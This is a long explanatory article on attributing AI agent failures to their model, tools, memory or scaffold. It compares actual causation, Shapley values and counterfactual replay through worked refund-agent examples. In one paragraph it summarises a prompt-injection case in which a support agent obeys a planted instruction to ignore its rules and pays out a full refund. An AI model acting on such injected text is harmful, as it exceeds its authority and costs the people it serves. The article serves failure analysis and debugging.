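# Which component caused an AI agent's failure? Actual causation, Shapley values and counterfactual replay compared

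## The parts of an AI agent and the question of what caused a failure

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. For example, the model might read a customer's complaint, request the order record, request a refund and write a reply. Companies use agents to repair software, answer support requests and search the web. Agents sometimes fail at these tasks, as when repaired software still fails its tests or the wrong customer gets a refund. Someone then has to decide which part of the agent to fix. The language model is the best-known part and tends to get the blame, but an agent also depends on tools, stored notes and ordinary code, and a fault in any of them can cause a failure.

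Researchers use the term failure attribution for finding which part of an agent caused a failure. There are three competing formal methods, all with roots outside AI. The Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causation comes from computer science and philosophy, and Shapley values come from game theory. Counterfactual replay, which runs the agent again with one thing changed, comes from software debugging tools. Applied to the same run, the three methods can give different answers about which part was responsible.

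### One run from start to finish

*How the agent loop works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, contains a small example. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file. In the first turn, the model outputs a request to run the tests, and the software around it runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. In the second turn, the model outputs requests to read auth.ts and its test file, and the software returns their contents. In the third, it outputs requests to edit auth.ts and then run the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it outputs a sentence announcing the fix and no further requests, and the run ends.

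The model itself never touched a file. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the same division of labour for the company's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The surrounding code builds a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far, and this prompt is the model's only input. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the code runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one message from the user.

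An agent has several components, which are the parts that somebody can blame for a failure and repair. The model is the language model itself. A tool is a function the model can request, such as a file editor or a refund form. A memory store keeps information outside the current prompt for later steps or runs. The scaffold is the code around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and applies checks. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness", and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as synonyms.

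Besides passing messages back and forth, the scaffold can refuse a tool call under a permission rule, in which case the model receives a rejection notice instead of a result. It can also stop the run after a fixed number of turns. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the most text it can handle in one call), the Codex scaffold replaces the history with a shorter substitute. If the substitute omits a detail, the model has to work without it from then on.

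An agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its steps and the tool results it saw. In the auth.ts run, the trajectory is the four turns and everything the tools returned. A trajectory does not establish whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked, but the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

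An outcome check is a rule that sorts runs into successes and failures. For auth.ts, the natural rule is whether the tests pass. τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated airline and shop conversations, compares the final database with a target state, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. Its successor, τ²-bench, multiplies two scores, each 0 or 1, so a run must meet both conditions to succeed. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the database must end in exactly the state that the correct actions would have produced, and the agent must have told the customer every fact the case requires.

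### Which step, which component, or which tendency

"What caused the failure?" can mean three different things, and one episode from a coding benchmark shows all of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three language models in each of three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Two of the scaffolds gave the agent a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, than the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a compiled module and the grader then crashed.

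The rebuild step caused those 13 crashes. The component most naturally held responsible is the scaffold, since it supplied the mismatched copy of Node and the model had no evident reason to reject it. Across all the runs on this benchmark, however, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a task was solved, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task itself. These findings are compatible because the variance figures describe all the runs, not the 13 crashes in particular. A developer who used the 0.3% to rule out the scaffold as the cause of those crashes would look for the fault in the wrong place.

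Even in a short trajectory, it can be hard to tell which step caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent checks the order, decides on a refund, pays the money out and sends the customer a courteous note. The payment is the harmful action, but it only carries out the decision made in the step before. *HPFA* (2026) makes the general point that errors spread from one part of an agent to the next, so a failure need not begin where it shows. Finding the right step still doesn't establish which component caused the failure, because the model made the bad decision from a prompt the scaffold had built, and perhaps from a record some tool had returned.

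The distinction between a single event and a general tendency is much older than AI. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern contrasts two claims, neither of which follows from the other. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim of type causality, while the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year is one of actual causality.

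Much of the published evidence about models and scaffolds concerns their general effects rather than the causes of particular failures. Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept one language model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of a single scaffold, Qwen Code, on 50 bug-fixing tasks. Success rates did not improve significantly over the releases, while later versions used nearly twice the computation. They ran the experiment because they had noticed that people in user forums usually blamed the model when their agent got worse after a scaffold update.

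*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) pooled many teams' results on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, and estimated how much each part of an agent contributes to differences in ability. Where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81% of the variance, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. These shares are fragile, since restricting the data to runs with one disclosed model changes them to 68%, 24% and 7%. They also differ greatly from the 2.7% and 0.3% in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, mostly because that paper splits up the variation in individual passes and failures, where task difficulty far outweighs everything else, while *Model or Scaffold?* splits up only the differences in ability between agents.

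Another reason not to read such shares as blame is that a defect common to every scaffold adds nothing to the variance between scaffolds, however many runs it ruins. The 81% is therefore consistent with *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and a hundred practitioner records, which concludes that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

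### Two variables and an intervention

To ask precisely what caused a particular failure, we need to specify what depends on what. A structural causal model does this with a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that shows how its value depends on the others.

The auth.ts run will do as an example. Anthropic notes that a limit of two tool-using turns would have stopped the run before the edit. Suppose somebody had set that limit. Let *L* be 1 if the limit is on and 0 if it is off, and let *F* be 1 if the tests still fail at the end. The equation is

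*F* = *L*.

The value of *L* comes from outside the model, from whoever configured the agent. Halpern calls a full setting of such outside factors a context. Once the context is fixed, the equations determine everything else, and here they give *L* = 1 and *F* = 1.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets everything downstream follow. Formally, it replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. Setting *L* to 0 makes *F* 0, because the run now reaches the edit and the tests pass. Setting *F* to 0 (a programmer repairs auth.ts by hand) leaves *L* at 1, because repairing the file does not switch off the turn limit. Ordinary algebra has no such direction, and neither does a correlation in logs, which would show only that turn limits and failures occur together.

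This is the but-for test, which lawyers have long used. The limit is a but-for cause of the failure if both occurred and some other value of *L* would have led to success. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea, that a cause makes things turn out differently from how they would have without it.

The but-for test is enough for many failures. Halpern proves that any single event that passes it also counts as a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. But an event that fails the test can still be a cause under that definition, as two patterns show.

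In overdetermination, two or more causes are present and each alone is enough for the outcome. Suppose that in a τ²-bench case the booking tool writes the wrong date into the database and the model separately forgets to mention a fee the customer had to hear about. The score is 0 × 0 = 0. Repairing only the tool makes it 1 × 0, and repairing only the omission makes it 0 × 1, so the score stays at zero either way and neither fault passes the but-for test. Halpern's example is a forest fire with both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match, either of which would have burned the forest down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that Lewis thought such cases made poor tests of a theory, because people have no clear judgement about them. The agent case is clearer for an engineer, who needs to fix both faults.

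In preemption, one cause produces the outcome and thereby stops a backup from acting. This would happen in the auth.ts example if, besides the two-turn limit, a permission rule forbade any change to the file. Without the limit, the run would reach the edit, the scaffold would refuse it and the tests would still fail. Without the rule, the limit would still end the run. Again, removing either one alone doesn't make the tests pass, but this time only the limit caused the failure, because the run stopped before the model had asked for an edit and the rule never refused anything. In the textbook version, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later.

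The same equation fits both patterns. "The run fails if either fault is present" describes the tool and the forgotten fee as well as it describes the limit and the rule. Halpern makes this point about the fire and bottle examples, which are indistinguishable in a model that contains only the two possible causes and the result. Adding a variable for what happened in between distinguishes them. In the auth.ts case, this variable would record whether the scaffold refused an edit, and its value in the real run is 0 because the scaffold refused none.

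### What each method takes in and gives back

Given a structural causal model, the context of the real run, an outcome and a candidate event, the Halpern–Pearl definition can be used to determine whether the candidate is an actual cause of the outcome. Testing every candidate yields a set of actual causes. The test is the but-for test, except that some other variables, called the witness, may be held at the values they really had. A cause can also be a combination of events. In the latest version of the definition, the match and the lightning are a cause together, but neither is a cause alone. The set is unranked, but a companion measure, the degree of responsibility, gives each member a number from 0 to 1. Du and Chen (2026), who describe *Audita*, a system for auditing groups of agents, point out that these numbers are not shares. For example, two faults that were both necessary for a failure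 each get a degree of 1.

Shapley values divide a total among components. Computing them requires a number for every combination of components, such as the failure rate with only those components switched on. Each component is assigned its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the components could be added, and these contributions sum to the difference between having all of the components and having none. The method doesn't require equations or knowledge of how the components influence one another, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component and reaches 1,024 at ten. What the total describes depends on where the numbers come from. Shah computes Shapley values for the steps of a single run, while a team that switches scaffold features on and off over a whole benchmark learns about a general tendency.

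Counterfactual replay involves restoring a run to an earlier point, changing one thing there, and seeing how the outcome changes. Running the agent takes the place of the equations in a causal model. Because a language model can choose differently each time, a single rerun proves little, so a careful replay measures the change in how often the failure occurs over many reruns. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that explanations of agent failures need evidence of this kind, either for the run in question or through an estimator that has been checked against such evidence. They write that a judge who reads a finished transcript and labels the error cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. That seems right, though replay also requires the restored state to match the original.

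### Choices that come before the calculation

All three methods require someone to first choose the variables, the "correct" values to substitute for the real ones, and the definition of failure. These choices can't be calculated, and they come up in every real case.

Which component caused a failure depends partly on how the agent is divided into variables. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts all of an agent's memory, from the context window to the long-term database, inside the scaffold, which it calls the harness. On that division, an outdated note that misleads the model is a scaffold failure. If the memory store is treated as a separate component, the same note in the same run is a memory failure. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Judea Pearl observe that an event can be a cause in one causal model and not in a closely related one. They call this "a feature of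 our model, not a bug", because it moves the argument to the question of which causal model represents the situation better. This is more of a problem when one company supplied the AI model, another wrote the scaffold, and each would like to draw the boundaries.

The choice of replacement value matters just as much. Suppose the auth.ts run failed at its two-turn limit. Lowering the limit to one would not help, but raising it to three would make the run succeed, since it used three turns with tool calls. A decision by the model has many more possible replacements. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error in a failed run as a mistake whose replacement by a "correct" action would have turned failure into success, so someone has to specify the correct action. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several minimally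 edited corrections for each step. If none of them is any good, the method will miss a step that did cause the failure. Shah's basic replay needs no correct action because it has the same model choose again, but it therefore measures something different, which is how often that model, in that position, would have gone on to fail. Shapley values also require replacements, because an agent cannot run with its scaffold removed.

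Failure also has to be defined. Du and Chen let the operator decide which outcome to investigate, such as an injury or a ruined batch of goods. Benchmarks define failure in advance, with some strange results. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a τ²-bench flight booking by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better solution. The model's choice caused a failure according to the written check, but there was no failure to explain if the outcome is judged by the customer's interests. Conversely, the airline test in *AppSci-Bench* records whether the agent obeyed company policy but gives that score zero weight, so an agent can break a rule and still pass if it reaches the right database state.

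Sometimes an agent does everything it was told and still fails because the tests are faulty. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which found that a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. An analysis limited to the model, the tools, the memory store and the scaffold would miss the tests, which most need repair in such cases.

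## The Halpern–Pearl definition applied to a refund with two bad inputs

This section uses a constructed case small enough to check by hand. A customer asks a shop's support agent to refund an order that is past the shop's 30-day limit. The agent's memory store holds a note from an earlier conversation that lists the order as eligible, which was true at the time. A lookup tool with a bug in its date arithmetic also returns "eligible". The model needs only one of these inputs to issue the refund, and it doesn't compare either with the purchase date on the order record. The scaffold doesn't require an employee to approve refunds, so the refund goes through. The outcome check counts a run as a failure if the shop refunds an ineligible order.

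Four variables describe the faults. Each is 1 if the fault is present and 0 if somebody has repaired it.

- *L*: the language model does not cross-check against the order record.
- *S*: the scaffold lacks an approval step.
- *M*: the memory store holds the stale note.
- *T*: the lookup tool has the date bug.

The failure *F* follows from them:

*F* = *L* and *S* and (*M* or *T*).

In the real run all four faults are present, so *F* is 1.

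### Three conditions and four faults

Halpern published the current version of the definition in 2015 and presented it as his best in his 2016 book *Actual Causality*. A candidate cause is a set of one or more variables with the values they really had. It is an actual cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions.

- **Occurrence.** The candidate and the outcome both happened.
- **Dependence.** The outcome disappears when the candidate's variables take some other values while a chosen set of further variables, the witness, stays at its real values. The witness may be empty.
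- **Minimality.** No smaller part of the candidate meets the conditions of occurrence and dependence.

In Halpern's notation, the dependence condition is [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*\*] ¬*φ*, where *X* is the candidate, *x*′ its altered values, *W* the witness, *w*\* the witness's real values and ¬*φ* the absence of the outcome. The minimality condition excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

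All four faults occurred. If *L* changes to 0, *F* becomes 0 with nothing held fixed, so the missing cross-check is a cause. The missing approval step is a cause for the same reason. If *M* changes to 0, *F* is 1 and 1 and (0 or 1), which is still 1. None of the eight possible witnesses (choices of which of *L*, *S* and *T* to hold fixed) changes this, because each variable can only be held at its actual value of 1. So the stale note is not a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning neither is the faulty tool.

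Changing *M* and *T* together prevents the refund, but changing only one of them doesn't, so {*M*, *T*} is a joint cause. The pair {*L*, *M*} is not a joint cause, because *L* is a cause on its own. The complete list of causes is *L*, *S* and {*M*, *T*}.

According to *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025), a group whose choices caused an outcome in this sense had a strategy to prevent it, provided everyone else acted as the equations prescribe. The people who maintain the memory store and those who maintain the tool could have prevented this refund only by acting together.

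Halpern often suggests calling any member of a joint cause a cause, as *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) points out. That is closer to ordinary speech, but it puts all four faults on one list and hides the difference between a fault that was necessary and one that had a duplicate. The degree of responsibility brings the difference back. For the 2015 definition it is

1 / (number of variables in the cause + number of variables in the witness),

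using whichever cause and witness give the largest result. *L* and *S* are causes of size 1 with empty witnesses, so each gets 1. *M* and *T* belong to a cause of size 2, also with an empty witness, so each gets 1/2. The four numbers add up to 3, whereas the Shapley values of the same refund add up to 1.

Chockler and Halpern introduced the measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), with a slightly different formula. They defined a candidate cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. If someone wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each winning voter has a degree of 1. For the stale note, one other variable must change (the tool must be fixed), so the degree is again 1/2. *Causality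 and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people allocate responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance, which requires applying it to runs that go well. Suppose the model cross-checks but the scaffold still lacks an approval step. The shop keeps its money, and the cross-check has a degree of responsibility of 1 for that, so the shop would lose money if the cross-check failed. With both safeguards in place, each has a degree of 1/2, and the shop loses money only if both fail.

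### Why there are three versions

Halpern and Judea Pearl published the first version in 2001 and a revised one in 2005. Unlike the 2015 version, both allow the witness to take values it never had. To test the stale note, an analyst may therefore suppose that the tool worked. The note then determines whether the refund goes out, so it is a cause by itself. By the same argument, the tool is too.

On its own, this test would count almost anything as a cause. The 2001 version therefore adds a sufficiency condition. When the candidate has its real value, the outcome must still happen under the supposition, no matter which of the remaining variables are reset to their real values.

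The 2001 version was not strict enough, as Mark Hopkins and Pearl showed in 2003 with a prisoner who dies if *A* loads *B*'s gun and *B* shoots, or if *C* loads and shoots his own gun. *A* loads *B*'s gun, *B* does not shoot, and *C* kills the prisoner. The 2001 version counts *A*'s loading as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if *B* had shot and *C* had not. The same problem could easily arise with an agent. If the stale note sits in memory but the scaffold never puts it into the prompt, and the tool's wrong answer leads to the refund, the unread note still counts as a cause.

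The 2005 version requires the outcome to still occur even when the analyst makes only some of the supposed changes. If *C* doesn't shoot and *B* does what he really did, the prisoner lives, so *A*'s loading is no longer a cause. But other odd results remained. In a 17–2 election, the two losing votes are not causes of the winner's victory. If a third candidate stands and receives no votes, they become causes under both older versions, because some of the winner's supporters could have voted for the third candidate instead.

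In 2015, Halpern prohibited supposed values altogether, on the ground that what matters is what actually happened. Variables in the witness can only be held at the values they actually took. This makes the sufficiency condition redundant and the definition stricter. Halpern proves that every member of a cause under the 2015 version is also a cause under the other two. The losing votes are a counterexample to the converse.

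### The tool as a backup

Suppose now that the scaffold calls the lookup tool only when memory holds nothing about the order. A new variable *C* is 1 if the scaffold calls the tool and 0 if it doesn't:

*C* = 1 − *M*

*F* = *L* and *S* and (*M* or (*C* and *T*)).

In the real run the note is present, so *C* is 0 and *F* is 1. The tool has the same bug as before, but it never ran.

Repairing only one bad input still doesn't prevent the refund. If somebody deletes the note, the scaffold calls the tool, which returns "eligible", and the refund goes out. If somebody fixes the tool but leaves the note, the refund goes out because of the note.

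With *C* held at 0, changing *M* to 0 leaves the model with no source that returns "eligible", so *F* becomes 0 and the stale note is a cause by itself. Its witness contains one variable, so its degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The tool is not a cause by itself, because changing *T* makes no difference while *M* is 1, and *M* can only be held at its actual value, 1. The tool is not part of a joint cause {*M*, *T*} either, since *M* now meets the conditions without it.

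| | Model consults both sources | Scaffold calls the tool only if memory is silent |
|---|---|---|
| *L*, no cross-check | cause, 1 | cause, 1 |
| *S*, no approval step | cause, 1 | cause, 1 |
| *M*, stale note | half of a joint cause, 1/2 | cause by itself, 1/2 |
| *T*, faulty tool | half of a joint cause, 1/2 | not a cause, 0 |
| Somebody repairs only *M* | refund goes out | refund goes out |
| Somebody repairs only *T* | refund goes out | refund goes out |

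This describes the run well but doesn't identify everything that needs fixing. If an engineer deleted only the note because it was named as the cause, the tool would soon cause the same refund.

The two older versions of the definition wrongly count the tool as a cause, even though it never ran. Both let an analyst suppose that memory was silent and the scaffold called the tool, in which case the tool's bug decides the outcome. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) includes a case with this structure among its test cases for the definitions. Adding a variable for "the tool returned a wrong answer during this run" removes the problem, because the sufficiency condition fails once that variable is reset to its actual value, 0. The 2015 version avoids the problem without the extra variable.

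The two formulas for responsibility also now give different results. Chockler and Halpern count only variables that change, and holding *C* at 0 changes nothing, so their formula gives the stale note a degree of 1, while the cause-plus-witness count gives 1/2. They noticed this in the rock-throwing example, where Suzy's degree is 1 in the detailed causal model. They added that it falls to 1/2 for anyone who won't consider a world in which Billy, a perfect shot, throws and misses. The corresponding world here is one in which memory supplies nothing and the scaffold, contrary to its own code, doesn't call the tool. Du and Chen use the cause-plus-witness count in their audit system. Anyone who quotes a degree of responsibility in a dispute should state which count produced it, since the choice can double the number.

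### Blame before the event

Responsibility assumes full knowledge of what happened. Chockler and Halpern define a separate quantity, the degree of blame, for what a person could have expected beforehand. It is the expected degree of responsibility over all the situations the person considered possible:

blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it).

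In one example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman considers all ten equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

For the first refund agent, suppose the staff believed that the model skips its cross-check half the time, and that the note and the tool are each wrong one time in ten, all independently. The engineer who left out the approval step has a degree of responsibility of 1 whenever the model skips its check and at least one source is wrong. This has probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), so the engineer's blame is 0.095. If a colleague with the same beliefs knowingly leaves a stale note in memory and the model skips its check, the colleague's responsibility is 1 when the tool is right and 1/2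 when it is wrong. The colleague's blame is therefore 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2), or 0.475.

The missing approval step has twice the responsibility of the stale note after the event, even though, judged beforehand, leaving the note there deserves five times as much blame as omitting the step. I expect most people would find both rankings reasonable, which is a reason to keep responsibility and blame separate.

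Blame also depends on which beliefs are used to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing its well-documented side effects. The doctor's blame is 0 when calculated from what the doctor believed, but high when calculated from what the doctor should have known. If the tool's published error log showed that it was wrong half the time, the engineer should have known that, and the blame for omitting the approval step rises from 0.095 to 0.275.

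### Who chooses the variables

Researchers have not settled on a definition of actual causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of proposals and counterexamples. It reviews four leading versions of the dependence condition, three from the Halpern–Pearl line and one from Beckers. Many of the disputes are about which variables belong in the causal model.

In the first refund agent, adding one variable changes which components count as causes. Let *B* be 1 if the tool was wrong and the memory was not. The failure can then be written as *F* = *L* and *S* and (*M* or *B*), which gives the same result as the old equation for every combination of faults. Because *B* was 0 in the real run, an analyst can now hold it at 0 while repairing the note. That repair prevents the refund, so the note becomes a cause by itself and the tool is no longer part of any cause.

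Halpern does the same thing to the example of a forest fire with lightning and a dropped match, and defends the result. He argues that including a variable for how the fire started suggests that the analyst cares how it started. But the supplier of the lookup tool would have an interest in proposing *B*, and the supplier of the memory store in proposing its mirror image.

The equations with *B* also describe the backup agent, if *B* means that the tool ran and gave a wrong answer. We therefore cannot tell from the equations alone whether they represent a real sequence of events or are a convenient way of describing two simultaneous faults. We can tell from the trajectory, which shows whether the scaffold called the tool. A sensible rule for agents would be to admit an intermediate variable only if it corresponds to a separate event in the trajectory, which would exclude *B* from the model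 of the first agent.

Sometimes the definition gives a sensible answer only with extra variables. Clark Glymour and colleagues described a ranch where five people vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first person, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote against it, so it goes ahead. Under the 2015 definition, all five votes are causes or parts of causes, including the three against. Halpern agrees that only the first two should count, and gets that result by adding variables that record which voting rule produced the decision. Beckers replies that a better definition would not need these variables.

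### When one bad input copies the other

Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, their review of Halpern's book, object to how the 2015 definition handles a case in which one cause controls another. A gang leader orders an obedient henchman to shoot when he does, both fire, and either bullet would have killed the victim. Under the definition, the leader is a cause of the death, and the henchman is not even part of one. If the leader had not fired, the henchman would not have fired either, and the victim would have lived. If the henchman had refused, the leader's bullet would still have killed the victim. The reviewers call this result "morally intolerable", but Halpern told them that he accepts it.

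The refund has a version of this too, if the faulty tool wrote the stale note, so that *M* = *T*. Fixing the tool from the start would have prevented both bad inputs, so the tool is a cause by itself and the note is not a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour concede that this is the right answer for machinery, where an engineer wants the root cause. I agree, but the definition is about what would have happened if the tool had always worked. If an engineer fixes the tool today, the wrong note is still in the memory store, and the next run will read it.

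Beckers makes a related objection, that the definition treats similar cases inconsistently. Suppose a refund goes out if the note exists and the scaffold loads it, or if the tool returns "eligible". In the run, all three things happen. If they happen independently, the definition counts the note as part of a cause. It doesn't count the note if the scaffold loads it only because the tool returned "eligible", but it does if the tool returns "eligible" only because the scaffold loaded the note. Beckers thinks the note should count in all three cases, because it did the same thing in each.

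Beckers allows that somebody might find a consistent reason for these reversals, and the reason seems to be that the cases need different repairs. When the tool's answer triggers the loading of the note, fixing that answer stops both routes, and no minimal set of repairs includes the note. When the loading of the note triggers the tool's answer, fixing the answer leaves the loaded note in place, so a repair must also remove the note. This explanation won't satisfy a court that wants to know which inputs contributed, and Beckers's own definition is better for that purpose. Roughly, it counts an event as a cause if the event completes a set of actual conditions that guarantees the outcome, and the set would not guarantee the outcome without that event. On that definition, the note and the tool are both causes in the first refund agent, only the note is a cause in the backup agent, and both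 are causes when the tool wrote the note.

In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) gave up arguing from examples because people's intuitions about them differ. The new definition starts from the idea that a causal model may be more detailed than the evidence justifies. An event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in some suitably simplified version of the model. For Suzy and Billy, the simplification removes the link between Billy's rock hitting the bottle and the bottle breaking, and leaves open whether the bottle breaks when Suzy doesn't throw. Suzy's throw could then make a difference, so it counts as a cause. The results are almost identical to those of Beckers's earlier definition. The main advantages of the new one are that it provides a reason for those results and covers components that behave randomly.

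### Normality

People rarely name oxygen as the cause of a forest fire, although the fire needed it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that equations alone could not explain such judgements and added information about what is normal. In the version he later developed with Christopher Hitchcock, something counts as a cause only if the altered world used to show its effect is at least as normal as the real one. A forest without oxygen is much less normal than a real forest, so oxygen does not count as a cause. "Normal" can mean statistically common, or legally or morally required.

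In the refund case, this matters most for the missing safeguards. If the shop's policy requires an employee to approve refunds, a world with an approval step is more normal than the real one, and the step's absence remains a cause. If no shop of this kind has ever had such a step, its absence becomes a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire. A company could therefore remove its scaffold from the list of causes by showing that everyone else's scaffold lacks the same safeguards, unless a rule sets a higher standard.

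In the backup agent, taking normality into account undoes the result that the frozen witness was meant to produce. The stale note is a cause by itself only because of a world in which memory returns nothing and the scaffold doesn't call the tool. The scaffold's code rules that world out, so it is hardly normal. If we exclude that world, the smallest change that prevents the refund is to repair both the note and the tool, so the tool again counts as half of a joint cause even though it never ran.

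In his book, Halpern acknowledges the same problem for Suzy and Billy, and replies that a world where Billy throws and misses may not be so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour find this arbitrary. They distinguish four accounts of normality in the book and conclude that all four fail on the rock-throwing case, which the plain definition handles. For agents, it seems better to apply the plain definition to the events in a run and to discuss norms openly when deciding which missing safeguards to include as variables.

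Normality also doesn't help when an opponent reacts to the agent. In an example from *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, an assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poison fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. With a normality ordering that takes the assassin's habits into account, nothing is a cause of the death, not even the poisoning. The paper instead applies minimality to the cause and the witness together, which leaves only the poisoning as a cause.

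The same paper objects that having a backup plan can lower an agent's degree of responsibility. An assassin who poisons the water, and would not have tried again, has a degree of 1 for the death. An assassin who would have poisoned it later if the first attempt had not taken place has a degree of only 1/2, despite being more determined. The proposed correction leaves an agent's own actions out when counting the size of the witness, which restores the degree to 1. The stale note in the backup agent also has a degree of 1/2 because a second fault would have caused the failure without it. If one company supplied both the memory store and the code that decides when to call the tool, that company would benefit from the lower degree.

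### The cost of finding a witness

With four variables, a person can try every witness. A run with 50 variables has 2⁴⁹ possible witnesses for one candidate, or about 560 trillion. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete. This means a proposed witness is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For joint causes, the problem is complete for a somewhat harder class, D₁ᴾ, because the analyst must also show that no smaller set would suffice.

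The earlier versions are harder still in general. Under the 2001 version, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class in which even checking a proposed witness can require a search, because the sufficiency condition covers every subset of the remaining variables. If every variable has only two values, the problem is NP-complete. The 2005 version is in a higher class, D₂ᴾ, because its causes are not always single events. Computing the degree of responsibility adds little difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) gives a method for the 2005 version that repeatedly halves the range of possible degrees, so the number of hard subproblems it must solve grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. All these results describe the worst case. A short run with a few suspect events is still easy to analyze, and Du and Chen search exhaustively within the part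 of the record that leads to the incident.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with sampling. Its method, probabilistic causal impact, draws witnesses at random and measures how much the candidate matters on average, instead of checking whether any witness exists. A simplified version for the backup agent changes one input to 0 and tosses a coin for each other variable to decide whether to hold it at its real value. Changing the stale note prevents the refund whenever *C* is held at its real value, which happens half the time, while changing the tool never prevents it.

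Their main example has the same structure. A bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else, including Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not have helped, but her credit played no part because the bank never looked at it, like the tool that never ran. The method ranks her gender above her credit when it uses witnesses and below it when it doesn't.

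On an artificial model that included overdetermination and preemption, the scores agreed with actual causation in all ten checks, and the method still worked at sizes where exact enumeration exceeded a 60-minute limit. Urbaniak and colleagues also prove that, under stated conditions, a candidate's score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause. Sampling can still miss a dependency that appears only under a rare witness, and in the worst case finding it takes as much work as enumeration. The method also needs a probabilistic causal model that can generate altered runs. A shop that has only the log of a bad refund doesn't have such a model.

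## Shapley values for five scaffold parts tested in 32 combinations

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide money among players who earned it together. An auditor can use the same arithmetic to divide responsibility for a failure among an agent's components, without needing a causal model.

### Four shares of one refund

In the refund agent whose model consults both sources, the refund goes out when *L* and *S* and (*M* or *T*) hold. If we add the four faults to a sound agent one at a time, in some order, the refund starts going out after one of the additions, and we blame the fault we just added. A fault's Shapley value is the fraction of all orders in which we blame it.

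Four faults can be added in 24 orders. Adding the stale note triggers the failure only if *L* and *S* are already present and *T* is not, which happens in two orders (*L*, *S*, *M*, *T* and *S*, *L*, *M*, *T*). Its value is therefore 2/24, or 1/12, and the faulty tool has the same value. *L* and *S* each trigger the failure in 10 of the other 20 orders, so each has a value of 10/24, or 5/12.

The general formula for component *i* is

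*φᵢ* = sum over all sets *C* without *i* of [|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*C* with *i*) − *v*(*C*)],

where *n* is the number of components, |*C*| is the number in the set and *v*(*C*) is the outcome with only the components in *C* switched on. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *C* come before *i* in a random order. For the note, only *C* = {*L*, *S*} contributes, and the fraction is 2! × 1! / 4! = 1/12.

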